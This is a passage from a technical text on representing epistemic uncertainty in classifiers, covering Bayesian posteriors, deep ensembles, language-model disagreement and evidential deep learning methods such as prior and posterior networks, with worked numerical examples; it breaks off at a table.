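Sets make the most sense when people could reasonably disagree about the prior. Manchingal and colleagues report better benchmark results for set-based networks than for Bayesian networks and ensembles, but these results are weak evidence about which representation of ignorance is right. Researchers also don't agree on how to summarise a set. Hüllermeier (2024), in *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that no split of a credal set's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts keeps all three measures well behaved while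 making the parts sum to the total. He accepts that prior knowledge will always influence epistemic uncertainty, and leaves open whether credal sets can represent it more objectively.

When the data are counts, an analyst can use Walley's model to check whether the choice of prior matters before committing to one. With 6 successes in 10 trials, the ticket that costs 0.55 is a good buy under some priors in the model and a bad one under others, so more trials would be worth running first. With 60 successes in 100, the ticket is a good buy under every prior in the model, so a single Dirichlet distribution is enough.

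## Obtaining a second-order distribution by Bayesian inference

When the data are class counts, Bayes' rule gives an exact Dirichlet distribution, and computing it takes one addition per class. Nobody can do the corresponding calculation exactly for a neural network that classifies photographs, so the second-order distribution depends on the approximation chosen as well as on the data.

### Updating from counts

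Suppose an automatic camera has photographed ten animals: six cats, three dogs and a fox. Before seeing the next photograph, a forecaster wants the probabilities θ that it shows each of the three species, and starts from the flat prior distribution Dir(1, 1, 1). Given θ, the ten labels have probability θ_1⁶·θ_2³·θ_3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the θ_k, so the multiplication adds each count to the matching parameter. The updated distribution, or posterior, is Dir(7, 4, 2).

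The posterior mean is (0.54, 0.31, 0.15), which lies between the prior mean and the observed frequencies. The probability of a cat has a standard deviation of 0.13. With ten times as many animals in the same proportions, the posterior would be Dir(61, 31, 11), with a mean of (0.59, 0.30, 0.11) and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the probability of a cat. In large samples, ten times the data divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2.

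The prior parameters act like counts from imaginary earlier observations. A forecaster who starts from Dir(10, 10, 10) and sees the same ten animals as the first forecaster reaches Dir(16, 13, 11), a narrower distribution with a mean of 0.40 for cat and a standard deviation of 0.08. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an introduction to the subject, notes that prior uncertainty can be "artificially small without the support of observations".

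Each observation raises the concentration S by 1, but it doesn't always narrow the distribution. If a forecaster holds Dir(18, 1, 1) and the next five animals are all dogs, the posterior is Dir(18, 6, 1). The standard deviation of the probability of cat rises from 0.065 to 0.088, because the five dogs move its mean away from 1. A score that depends only on S would show less uncertainty.

### From network weights to class probabilities

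For photographs, which seldom repeat, Bayesian learning instead puts a prior on the parameters w of a model, which for a neural network are its weights. Given training data D with inputs x_i and labels y_i, the posterior is

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Π_i p(y_i | x_i, w).

The same weights produce the predictions for every input, so a label for one photograph also changes the predictions for others.

At a new input x, each setting of the weights gives one vector of class probabilities. If we draw weights from the posterior and compute the vector for each draw, the vectors follow a distribution on the simplex. This is the second-order distribution Q at x. As a small example, suppose only three settings of the weights are possible:

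| Setting | Posterior probability | Vector for photograph 1 | Vector for photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| B | 0.4 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) |
| C | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |

The posterior over weights is the same for both photographs, but the first class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.03 for photograph 1 and 0.36 for photograph 2.

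Textbooks usually skip Q and give only its mean, the posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. For photograph 2 this mean is (0.54, 0.315, 0.145), which an ordinary classifier could also have returned. The terms are easy to confuse. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the sampled class probabilities but calls it the variance of the posterior predictive distribution. With two classes, the variance of the posterior predictive distribution is m(1−m), where m is the mean probability of one class, and does not depend on how widely the sampled probabilities vary around m.

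A wide posterior over weights need not produce a wide Q. Exchanging two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer with M units has M! equivalent arrangements. A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit's contribution among several. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses these redundancies for networks with one hidden layer. Even with unlimited data, the posterior over the weights does not shrink to a point, and along the redundant directions it still reflects the prior. But if the data determine the function the network computes, the variance of its prediction at any x goes to zero. Rügamer counts the remaining uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, although it has no effect on Q.

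### Approximating the posterior

Rescaling the posterior exactly requires integrating over all the weights at once, and even ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11.7 million of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the integral by moving randomly through the space of weights, under rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. It is the usual standard of accuracy for small networks. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) ran it on a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units, discarding 1,000 warm-up steps and keeping 200 samples. For ResNet-18, they sampled only the weights of the first one or two layers and fixed the rest at values from ordinary training.

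Variational inference looks for the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. A common choice gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, with a trainable mean and standard deviation. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)),

where q is the approximation and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The whole expression equals log p(D) minus the divergence of q from the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the expression brings q closer to the posterior.

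Assuming independent weights can badly distort the spread. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is normal, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.44. For an input whose score is w_1 + w_2, the score's standard deviation is then 0.62 instead of the correct 1.95. For an input whose score is w_1 − w_2, it is 0.62 instead of 0.45. The approximation therefore greatly understates the uncertainty at the first input and overstates it at the second. In a neural network, such errors can appear between two groups of training data. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Foong and co-authors showing that independent-weight approximations do not give good uncertainty estimates there.

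The Laplace approximation treats the weights of an ordinary trained network as the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards there, and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. For a coin with six heads in ten tosses and a flat prior, the peak is at 0.6 and the curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.137 for the exact posterior, Beta(7, 5). The method works on a network that someone else has already trained, but a full table of curvatures for ResNet-18 would have more than 100 trillion entries, so developers approximate the table or restrict it to some of the weights. The fitted distribution covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, even if other solutions also fit the data.

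Dropout, a common technique for preventing overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Most networks use all their units at test time, but Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off and records how the prediction varies across the resulting subnetworks. "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" interprets this procedure as a form of variational inference. The developer normally sets the dropout rate in advance, so the selection of units is just as random after a million training examples as after a hundred. More data can narrow the spread of predictions only by changing the weights.

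A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five or ten, trained separately on the same data. The networks differ in their random initial weights and usually in the order of the training examples. Each network contributes one vector of class probabilities at x.

| Method | What each draw is | Training | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | A setting of the weights visited by the chain | One very long run | One pass per sample |
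| Variational inference | Weights from a fitted distribution | One run, with about twice the parameters if weights are independent | One pass per sample |
| Laplace approximation | Weights from a normal distribution around one solution | One ordinary run plus a curvature calculation | One pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A random part of one network | One run with dropout | One pass per sample |
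| Deep ensemble | A separately trained network | One run per member | One pass per member |

### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

An ensemble weights its trained networks equally, whereas a posterior would weight them by prior plausibility and fit to the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) disputes what it describes as the usual view, that this makes ensembles less principled than Bayesian neural networks. Its argument uses empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior from the data. The prior under which the data are most probable puts all its mass on the networks that fit best. Because these networks fit equally well, updating on the data changes nothing, so an equal mixture of them can serve as both prior and posterior. However, such a prior no longer represents beliefs held before seeing the data, and any other weighting of these networks would work equally well.

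Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives a more practical defence. Random initial weights and noise in training produce varied solutions, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, acts as an implicit prior. Kirsch adds that the approximation to the posterior improves as the ensemble grows. But a larger ensemble only gives a better estimate of the distribution of solutions that this training procedure produces, which may differ from the posterior.

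The difference can be calculated for a simple model that predicts w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 and has one noiseless training example, with x = (1, 0) and y = 3. Training moves w_1 to 3 and leaves w_2 unchanged, so at x = (0, 1) each network in the ensemble predicts its own initial value of w_2. If the developer draws initial weights with standard deviation α, the ensemble's predictions also have standard deviation α. A Bayesian whose prior for w_2 has standard deviation τ would report a standard deviation of τ.

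Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for linear models with more weights than training examples. At every input, the variance of the ensemble is the Bayesian variance multiplied by (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the initial weights and τ is the scale of the prior. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, but its variances are the right size only if α equals τ. In practice, developers choose α to make training work well. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median error of 1.9%.

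Rügamer identifies another case of agreement. With unlimited data and a network of exactly the right size, the posterior and the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble both consist of the equivalent arrangements of one solution. These arrangements all give the same predictions, so in that limit Q has no spread for the ensemble to reproduce. Neither case shows that an ordinary ensemble of deep networks has the correct spread. Its spread can still be a useful measure of how much the prediction depends on randomness in training.

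### A finite cloud of vectors

Every method in the table normally produces a finite collection of probability vectors at x. The vectors are weighted equally, so the estimate of Q is a sum of equal point masses and has no smooth density. Drawing more vectors would approximate Q more closely, but Q is generally not a Dirichlet distribution. For example, a normal posterior over the weights of a two-class linear classifier gives a logistic-normal distribution over the class probabilities. For a deep network, Q usually doesn't belong to any named family of distributions.

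Unlike a Dirichlet, the cloud can have several peaks and any pattern of covariances, but it can be inaccurate when it contains few draws. If one explanation of the data has a posterior probability of 20% and gives very different predictions from the rest, five independent draws from the posterior will miss it about a third of the time. Even if the predictions are roughly normal, the standard deviation estimated from five draws is typically off by about 35%, and from 100 draws by about 7%. The average squared distance of the vectors from their own mean is also too small on average, by a factor of (M−1)/M for M draws, which is easy to correct. Some methods fit a Dirichlet to the cloud, which gives a convenient formula but loses any peaks and covariances that a Dirichlet can't represent.

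### What determines the spread at an input

Where there is little relevant data, the spread comes mostly from the prior, and a prior on weights is hard to interpret as a prior on class probabilities. In their Markov chain experiments, Rosso and colleagues gave the weights a prior standard deviation of 10 and called this weakly informative. But a wide prior on weights can strongly favor confident predictions. Suppose the difference between two classes' scores is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10. One of the classes then has a probability above 0.9 in 83% of draws, compared with 3% when the standard deviation is 1. Rosso and colleagues also tried priors they had tuned to produce reasonable functions, which addresses the problem more directly.

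More accurate inference does not correct an unsuitable prior. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that Q widens as inputs become less like the training data. Henning and co-authors, cited by Popescu and colleagues, found that the variance of Bayesian networks was unreliable for recognising unfamiliar inputs, even with infinitely wide networks or careful Markov chain sampling. The priors of those networks did not make the similarity of two predictions depend on the distance between their inputs. Popescu and colleagues instead build their classifier from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, and choose them so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

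The spread also depends on which functions the model can represent. Suppose a disease affects 90% of patients with a certain gene and 10% of those without it, and that half of all patients have the gene. Among 1,000 patients, about 500 will have the disease. If the model doesn't include the gene as an input and starts from a flat prior, its posterior for the probability of disease has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.016, although every patient's true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. Data from another 9,000 patients would reduce the standard deviation to 0.005, but the prediction would be no closer to any patient's true probability. Q can therefore become extremely narrow around a wrong probability when none of the functions available to the model is correct.

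### Disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, even though their extra weights give them more ways to fit the same data. They varied the size of both the network and the training set, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 draws. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found a region of low disagreement among large networks trained on little data, where they had expected disagreement to be greatest. They call this region the "hole".

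The training schedule may explain part of the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks with small training sets presumably received fewer updates and may have stayed close to their initial, uninformative predictions. This would not explain why disagreement on MNIST fell as networks grew, even with the same training set.

Kirsch proposes that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble. Suppose the predictions of separately trained networks have variance V. If we average them in groups of M, the group averages have variance V/M. The remaining V(1 − 1/M) is disagreement within the groups, which we cannot see by comparing the averages. When Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers this way, disagreement between the groups shrank as group size rose from 1 to 12. If the layers of a wide network also average over many internal units, separately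 trained wide networks would agree for the same reason.

To look for this effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at widths from 1 to 128 times a base size. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but the gap between average disagreement on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, and on digits fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on an entropy-based scale. Even so, disagreement ranked clothing above digits slightly more reliably in the wider networks. Kirsch then searched inside a single wide network for ten subnetworks that each classified digits well. These disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, but the search rewarded differences between the subnetworks, so it may have created some of the diversity it found. Kirsch accepts that these results do not prove the hypothesis.

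Kirsch also argues from the theory of infinitely wide networks that all initial weights lead to the same trained function and that disagreement disappears. This is not true in general. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, in the standard theory, a very wide network's trained predictions still contain a shift that depends on its random initial function. The shift vanishes at the training points if the network fits them exactly, but generally not elsewhere. Infinite width alone therefore cannot explain the decline in disagreement.

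The decline also does not appear with every method. Rosso and colleagues compared ResNets with between 11.7 and 60.2 million weights. Measured uncertainty rose with size under a variational method but not under Monte Carlo dropout, and they suspect a problem with dropout. For vision transformers, a different type of image classifier, uncertainty under dropout fell slowly with size. The two ResNet results cannot both describe the same posterior, although the posterior might behave differently in ResNets and vision transformers.

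### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, says that Bayesian and ensemble methods transfer only partially to text generation. It cites Kirsch for the claim that disagreement collapses with scale, but Kirsch's experiments used images and simple regression problems. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing language models of many sizes. Some of its ensembles consisted of models that differed only in random seed, while others paired similar models from different releases.

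They measured disagreement by how much pooling the members' predictions reduces the loss on new text. When the members differ only slightly, this measure behaves like a variance. Disagreement was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across model families. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced disagreement by between 17% and 37%. The reduction was slower for tokens that were hard to predict.

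Some decline is desirable, since a larger model makes smaller errors and has less to be uncertain about. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared disagreement with the rest of the avoidable loss, which remains after pooling. The rest fell faster than disagreement in every family, by 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase in size, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows how well an ideal predictor would do on ordinary text, but the estimates of γ do not depend on this.

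Training a large language model several times is expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to get models that disagree. One option is to train a single model part of the way and then continue in several separate runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, compared with fully independent runs, this loses a share of the disagreement equal to about 0.857·(b/T)^0.445, where b/T is the shared fraction of training. Sharing the first half loses 63%, and by the same formula sharing only the first 2.5% loses about 17%. They also trained models with an explicit reward for disagreeing. This increased disagreement but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them.

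Most Bayesian methods for language models start even later, after general training is complete. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones for a new task. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the Bayesian version, which puts a posterior on only the additional weights and averages predictions over samples from it. *BaRA* (2026) lists several ways to obtain this posterior, including ensembles, the Laplace approximation, and variational methods that learn the means and covariances during fine-tuning. Leaving the frozen weights out of the posterior makes these methods computationally feasible, but Q then contains no uncertainty about what those weights encode.

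Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this omits. Pairs of LoRA models that shared most of their training disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that continued from the same point with all their weights free to change. Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of Phi-2, a small language model, and found that the model's uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. They attribute this to the enormous amount of earlier training data. A posterior on the additional weights may still correctly describe the narrower uncertainty about fine-tuning when the original model is taken as given.

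Asking one model the same question many times takes the least compute, but it does not sample from Q. With fixed weights and a fixed question, the answers are all draws from a single first-order distribution, so their variety shows how spread out that distribution is, not whether another plausible model would agree. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore compares answers from several publicly available models of similar size. Two models may each repeat a different wrong answer every time, a problem that only the comparison reveals. Using existing models avoids new training, but they differ in their data and design as well as in their random seeds. Their disagreement therefore reflects the choices of several developers, and there is no prior or posterior to determine how much weight each model should have.

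## Obtaining a second-order distribution by evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods that obtain a second-order distribution from one network in one pass. An ensemble of ten networks, by comparison, needs ten training runs and ten passes for every new input. The evidential network outputs K positive numbers, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

These methods save computation by leaving out the posterior over weights. Malinin and Gales describe a complete prediction as having three levels: a label given θ, a distribution of θ given the input and the weights w, and a posterior over the weights given the data D. In symbols,

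p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | θ) · p(θ | x, w) · p(w | D) dθ dw.

Evidential methods then replace the posterior with a point mass at the trained weights, so the middle factor, which the network outputs directly, becomes Q. In a Bayesian neural network, Q is wide where different settings of the weights give different predictions. An evidential network has only one setting, so it must learn how wide to make Q. But each training photograph is labeled only with its class, and the correct width is not given. Early methods address this by adding a penalty to the loss, training on examples from outside the dataset, or estimating how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

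### Evidence, belief and vacuity

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, start from an ordinary classifier and replace its softmax function with one that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. They call the output e_k the evidence for class k and treat it as a count of supporting observations. The Dirichlet parameters are

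α_k = e_k + 1.

With no evidence, Q is therefore the flat distribution Dir(1, …, 1). Adding evidence works like a Bayesian update from counts, except that the evidence is a number produced by the trained network, not a count of observations.

The vocabulary comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete knowledge. An opinion in subjective logic divides one unit of belief among the classes and may leave some of it uncommitted, to express "I don't know". With S as the sum of the α_k, the belief in class k and the uncommitted remainder u are

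b_k = e_k/S and u = K/S.

The remainder u is the vacuity. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and foxes returns the evidence (8, 1, 0) for a photograph. The Dirichlet parameters are (9, 2, 1), and S is 12. The beliefs are 0.67 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0 for fox, and the vacuity is 0.25. The mean prediction is (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), which is each class's belief plus a third of the vacuity.

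*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule for turning an opinion into a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_k = W·b_k/u + W·a_k. Here a_k is the base rate of class k, meaning its probability before any evidence, and the constant W sets the weight of the base rates. Sensoy and colleagues' formula is the case with equal base rates and W = K.

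If W equals the number of classes, a given amount of evidence reduces vacuity much less when there are many classes. Nine units of evidence leave a vacuity of 0.25 with three classes, but 0.92 with 100. To give one class a mean probability of 0.9, with no evidence for any other, a network needs 17 units of evidence with three classes and 890 with 100.

Vacuity also does not depend on how the evidence is divided among the classes. Evidence of (3, 3, 3) favours no class, but it gives the same vacuity of 0.25 as (8, 1, 0). Subjective logic in its general form can assign belief to a group of classes such as "dog or fox", but the evidential network assigns it only to single classes.

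### The expected squared error

The network trains on ordinary labels. Let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A single vector θ would have the squared error Σ_k (y_k − θ_k)². Sensoy and colleagues average this error over Q. Because the average of θ_k² is m_k² plus the variance of θ_k,

E_Q[Σ_k (y_k − θ_k)²] = Σ_k (y_k² − 2y_k·m_k + m_k² + Var(θ_k))
= Σ_k (y_k − m_k)² + Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1).

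The loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the total variance of Q. If the photograph with evidence (8, 1, 0) shows a cat, the loss is 0.097 + 0.031 = 0.128. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.264 + 0.031 = 1.295. With no evidence, the loss would be 0.833 in both cases. Evidence therefore lowers the loss when it supports the correct class and raises it when it mostly supports a wrong one.

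Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance term for each class is always smaller than the squared error term, and interpret this as the loss prioritizing fitting the data over reducing variance. They also prove that the squared error of the mean falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class or removes some from the wrong class with the most evidence. The variance term does not contain the label, so for a given mean, a larger S always reduces it, whether or not the prediction is right.

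They also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results. They left the theoretical explanation to later work.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

A network can lower its overall loss while keeping some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit zero. Some sixes contain the same stroke. If such sixes are rare in the training data, reducing the evidence from the stroke would raise the loss on the zeros more than it would lower the loss on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues would prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network cannot classify correctly.

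"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" adds a penalty for evidence assigned to wrong classes. For each training example, the method sets the correct class's parameter to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet distribution from the flat one, so it is zero when there is no evidence for any wrong class, however much there is for the correct one.

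For evidence (8, 1, 0) on a photograph of a cat, the modified parameters are (1, 2, 1) and the penalty is 0.27. The single unit of evidence for dog causes this penalty, which is about twice the rest of the loss. For the same evidence on a photograph of a dog, the modified parameters are (9, 1, 1) and the penalty is 2.12.

Sensoy and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ_t = min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current pass through the training data, so the penalty reaches full strength on the tenth pass. If it were at full strength from the beginning, it could push the network towards flat distributions for examples that it misclassifies early on but could later learn.

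Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the penalty reduces all evidence near boundaries where classes overlap, and so mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a two-class problem where both labels are equally common for an input, evidence for either class counts as misleading half the time. With the penalty at full strength, the average loss is lowest when both parameters are about 1.12, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. More training examples would not change this result, so the network would remain almost as uncertain about the input as if it had no evidence.

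### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small image classifier, where the new output and loss reduced accuracy little or not at all. On MNIST digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network and 99.5% for Monte Carlo dropout. When trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network reached 83%, the ordinary network 76%, a deep ensemble 79% and dropout 84%.

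The digit classifiers were tested on letters, and the photograph classifiers on the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of their training. The evidential network's predictions came much closer to maximum entropy (equal probabilities for all classes) than those of the ordinary network, the ensemble, dropout and several variational methods.

This comparison used the entropy of the mean prediction, because the other methods had no vacuity score. The mean became flatter on unfamiliar images, but an ordinary probability vector can do that too, so the comparison does not show that vacuity adds anything to the mean. Sensoy and colleagues did use vacuity in a separate test on familiar images, where they discarded predictions whose vacuity was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose to 100%.

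They also rotated an image of the digit 1. The ordinary network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. In another test, they altered images slightly to cause errors. The dropout network kept the highest accuracy on the altered digits but remained confident when it was wrong, while the evidential network's wrong predictions had high entropy.

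### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales train the spread more directly, by specifying the Dirichlet distribution the network should output for each training example. They call such a network a prior network. For an image from the training set, the target is a sharp distribution near the corner of the correct class. For an image from outside the set, the target is the flat distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's output, averaged over both kinds of image.

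The developer decides how sharp the target distribution should be. Malinin and Gales set its concentration to 1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. A network that matched these targets would output the same concentration whether it was trained on 500 photographs or 50,000. The spread on familiar inputs therefore reflects the developer's choice rather than the amount of training data.

The developer also needs outside images. For digits, Malinin and Gales generated them from a statistical model of the training images, increasing the variance so that they would fall at the edge of the familiar region. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from CIFAR-100, which shows different objects. They then tested the CIFAR-10 network on three other collections. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen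 familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy of prediction | Monte Carlo dropout, entropy of mean | Prior network, entropy of mean | Prior network, entropy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Objects (TinyImageNet) | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

The prior network did best on all three. But the entropy of its mean prediction, which ignores the spread, did almost as well as the entropy of the whole distribution Q. Only the prior network was trained on outside images, so much of the improvement may come from those images and not from the Dirichlet output.

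Malinin and Gales point out that the classes in these datasets hardly overlap, so a flat mean prediction is already a good sign of an unfamiliar image. They therefore added heavy noise to the digits, in both training and testing, to make the classes harder to tell apart. The ordinary network's entropy score fell from 98.8 to 58.4, while the entropy of Q still scored 99.8. This is much better evidence for the second level. But mutual information, another common measure of the spread, scored only 22.3 when computed from the same prior network, so it usually ranked the familiar images as more uncertain.

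#### Reversing the divergence

The original loss also has a flaw where classes overlap. Suppose an input is labelled cat half the time and dog half the time, and the targets are Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1). The loss makes the network fit a single Dirichlet distribution to an even mixture of the two targets. The best fit is about Dir(0.28, 0.28, 0.17), which has its highest density at the corners and a lower concentration than the flat distribution. The network should output a sharp distribution midway between the cat and dog corners.

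Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, fix this by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. Averaging the reversed loss over labels is equivalent to averaging the target parameters. In the example, this gives Dir(51, 51, 1), which is sharply concentrated midway between cat and dog.

On CIFAR-10 the reversed loss cut the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. It also raised the detection scores for scenes and objects from about 92 to 95.7. Unlike the original loss, it did not need an added cross-entropy term to classify competitively.

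The results still depended heavily on the choice of outside images. Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as the outside data. It separated scenes from familiar photographs perfectly but scored only 57.8 on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 76.5 for the ensemble. They attribute this to the outside data and the classifier's limited accuracy, not to the new loss. But a user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

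Outside data can also help defend a classifier against images altered to cause misclassification. The same paper trained networks on such images, with the correct class as the target but a wide distribution around it. Attackers who knew about the defence then needed far more computation to change a prediction without raising the uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, the defence still partly worked after 1,000 attack steps, when the other defences had failed.

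### Posterior networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no set of outside images can represent everything a network might encounter. They also note that nothing limits the concentrations a prior network outputs for inputs unlike any it has seen, so these could correspond to far more observations than the training set contains.

Their alternative works in three steps. An encoder network turns the input x into a short vector of features z. For each class, a second component estimates the probability density p(z | k), which is high where the features of that class are common in the training data. It uses a normalising flow, a flexible model of a density that always integrates to 1. The method then multiplies the density by N_k, the number of training examples in the class, and adds the result to a flat prior:

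α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k).

Suppose each of three species has 1,000 training photographs, and the densities at z are 0.05 for cat, 0.002 for dog and 0 for fox. The pseudo-counts are then 50, 2 and 0, which gives Dir(51, 3, 1). Far from all the training features, the densities are close to zero and Q is nearly flat. Because each density integrates to 1, the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to N_k over the feature space, so higher counts in one region mean lower counts elsewhere. The network can therefore learn to be uncertain far from the data without training on any outside examples.

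The pseudo-counts are computed from densities, which depend on the units of the feature space, so they are not literal counts of similar photographs. With six features, halving every coordinate multiplies all the densities by 64. Whether an unfamiliar input gets a flat distribution also depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards whatever makes an image unusual, the image's features can land in a dense region, and its pseudo-counts will be high.

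Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the densities together, with the loss

E_Q[−log θ_y] − λ·H(Q),

where y is the correct class and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. With λ = 1, this is the usual objective of variational inference with a flat prior. For an input with one label and three classes, the best Dirichlet distribution would be Dir(2, 1, 1) or one of its rearrangements, exactly as if Bayes' rule had added that one label to the prior. In their experiments, however, they set λ to 0.00001. The best parameter for the correct class would then be 100,001, as if there had been 100,000 observations. What keeps the concentration down in practice is mainly the limit on the densities, not the loss.

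Charpentier and colleagues tested how well each method separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for perfect separation. On sensor readings from electric motors, with two of the 11 classes left out of training, the posterior network scored 88.7%, an ensemble 50.6% and a prior network 38.1%. When they removed the normalising flows, which provide the density estimate, the posterior network's score fell to 31.2%.

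A test with digits shows the weakness of relying on outside examples. A prior network trained with pictures of clothing as its outside data separated clothing from digits perfectly, but scored 78.1% on Japanese characters. The posterior network, which used no outside data, scored 97.2% on clothing and 94.6% on Japanese characters. When Charpentier and colleagues supplied the character images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the posterior network scored 100% and the prior network scored 9.1%.

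The results on photographs are less clear. With VGG16, a much larger image classifier, the posterior network scored 77.7% at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10, against 53.6% for dropout and 49.4% for a prior network with the reversed loss. But that prior network was a weak competitor, since it had only random noise as outside data and classified 64.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% with better outside data.

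Charpentier and colleagues also tried four encoders and scored each network by both its concentration and the highest probability in its mean prediction. With all four, the highest probability separated house numbers from familiar photographs better than the concentration did, scoring 80.2% with VGG16. This may be partly because the mean also moves towards equal probabilities as the pseudo-counts shrink.

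### Averaging inside or outside the loss

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) divides losses by whether they average over Q before or after scoring. An inner loss scores the mean prediction, L(y, E_Q[θ]), while an outer loss scores every θ and averages the scores, E_Q[L(y, θ)].

The difference affects how the loss depends on concentration. The next table compares two distributions with the same mean when the first class is correct. One has ten times the concentration of the other.

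| Loss | Dir(9, 2, 1) | Dir(90, 20, 10) |
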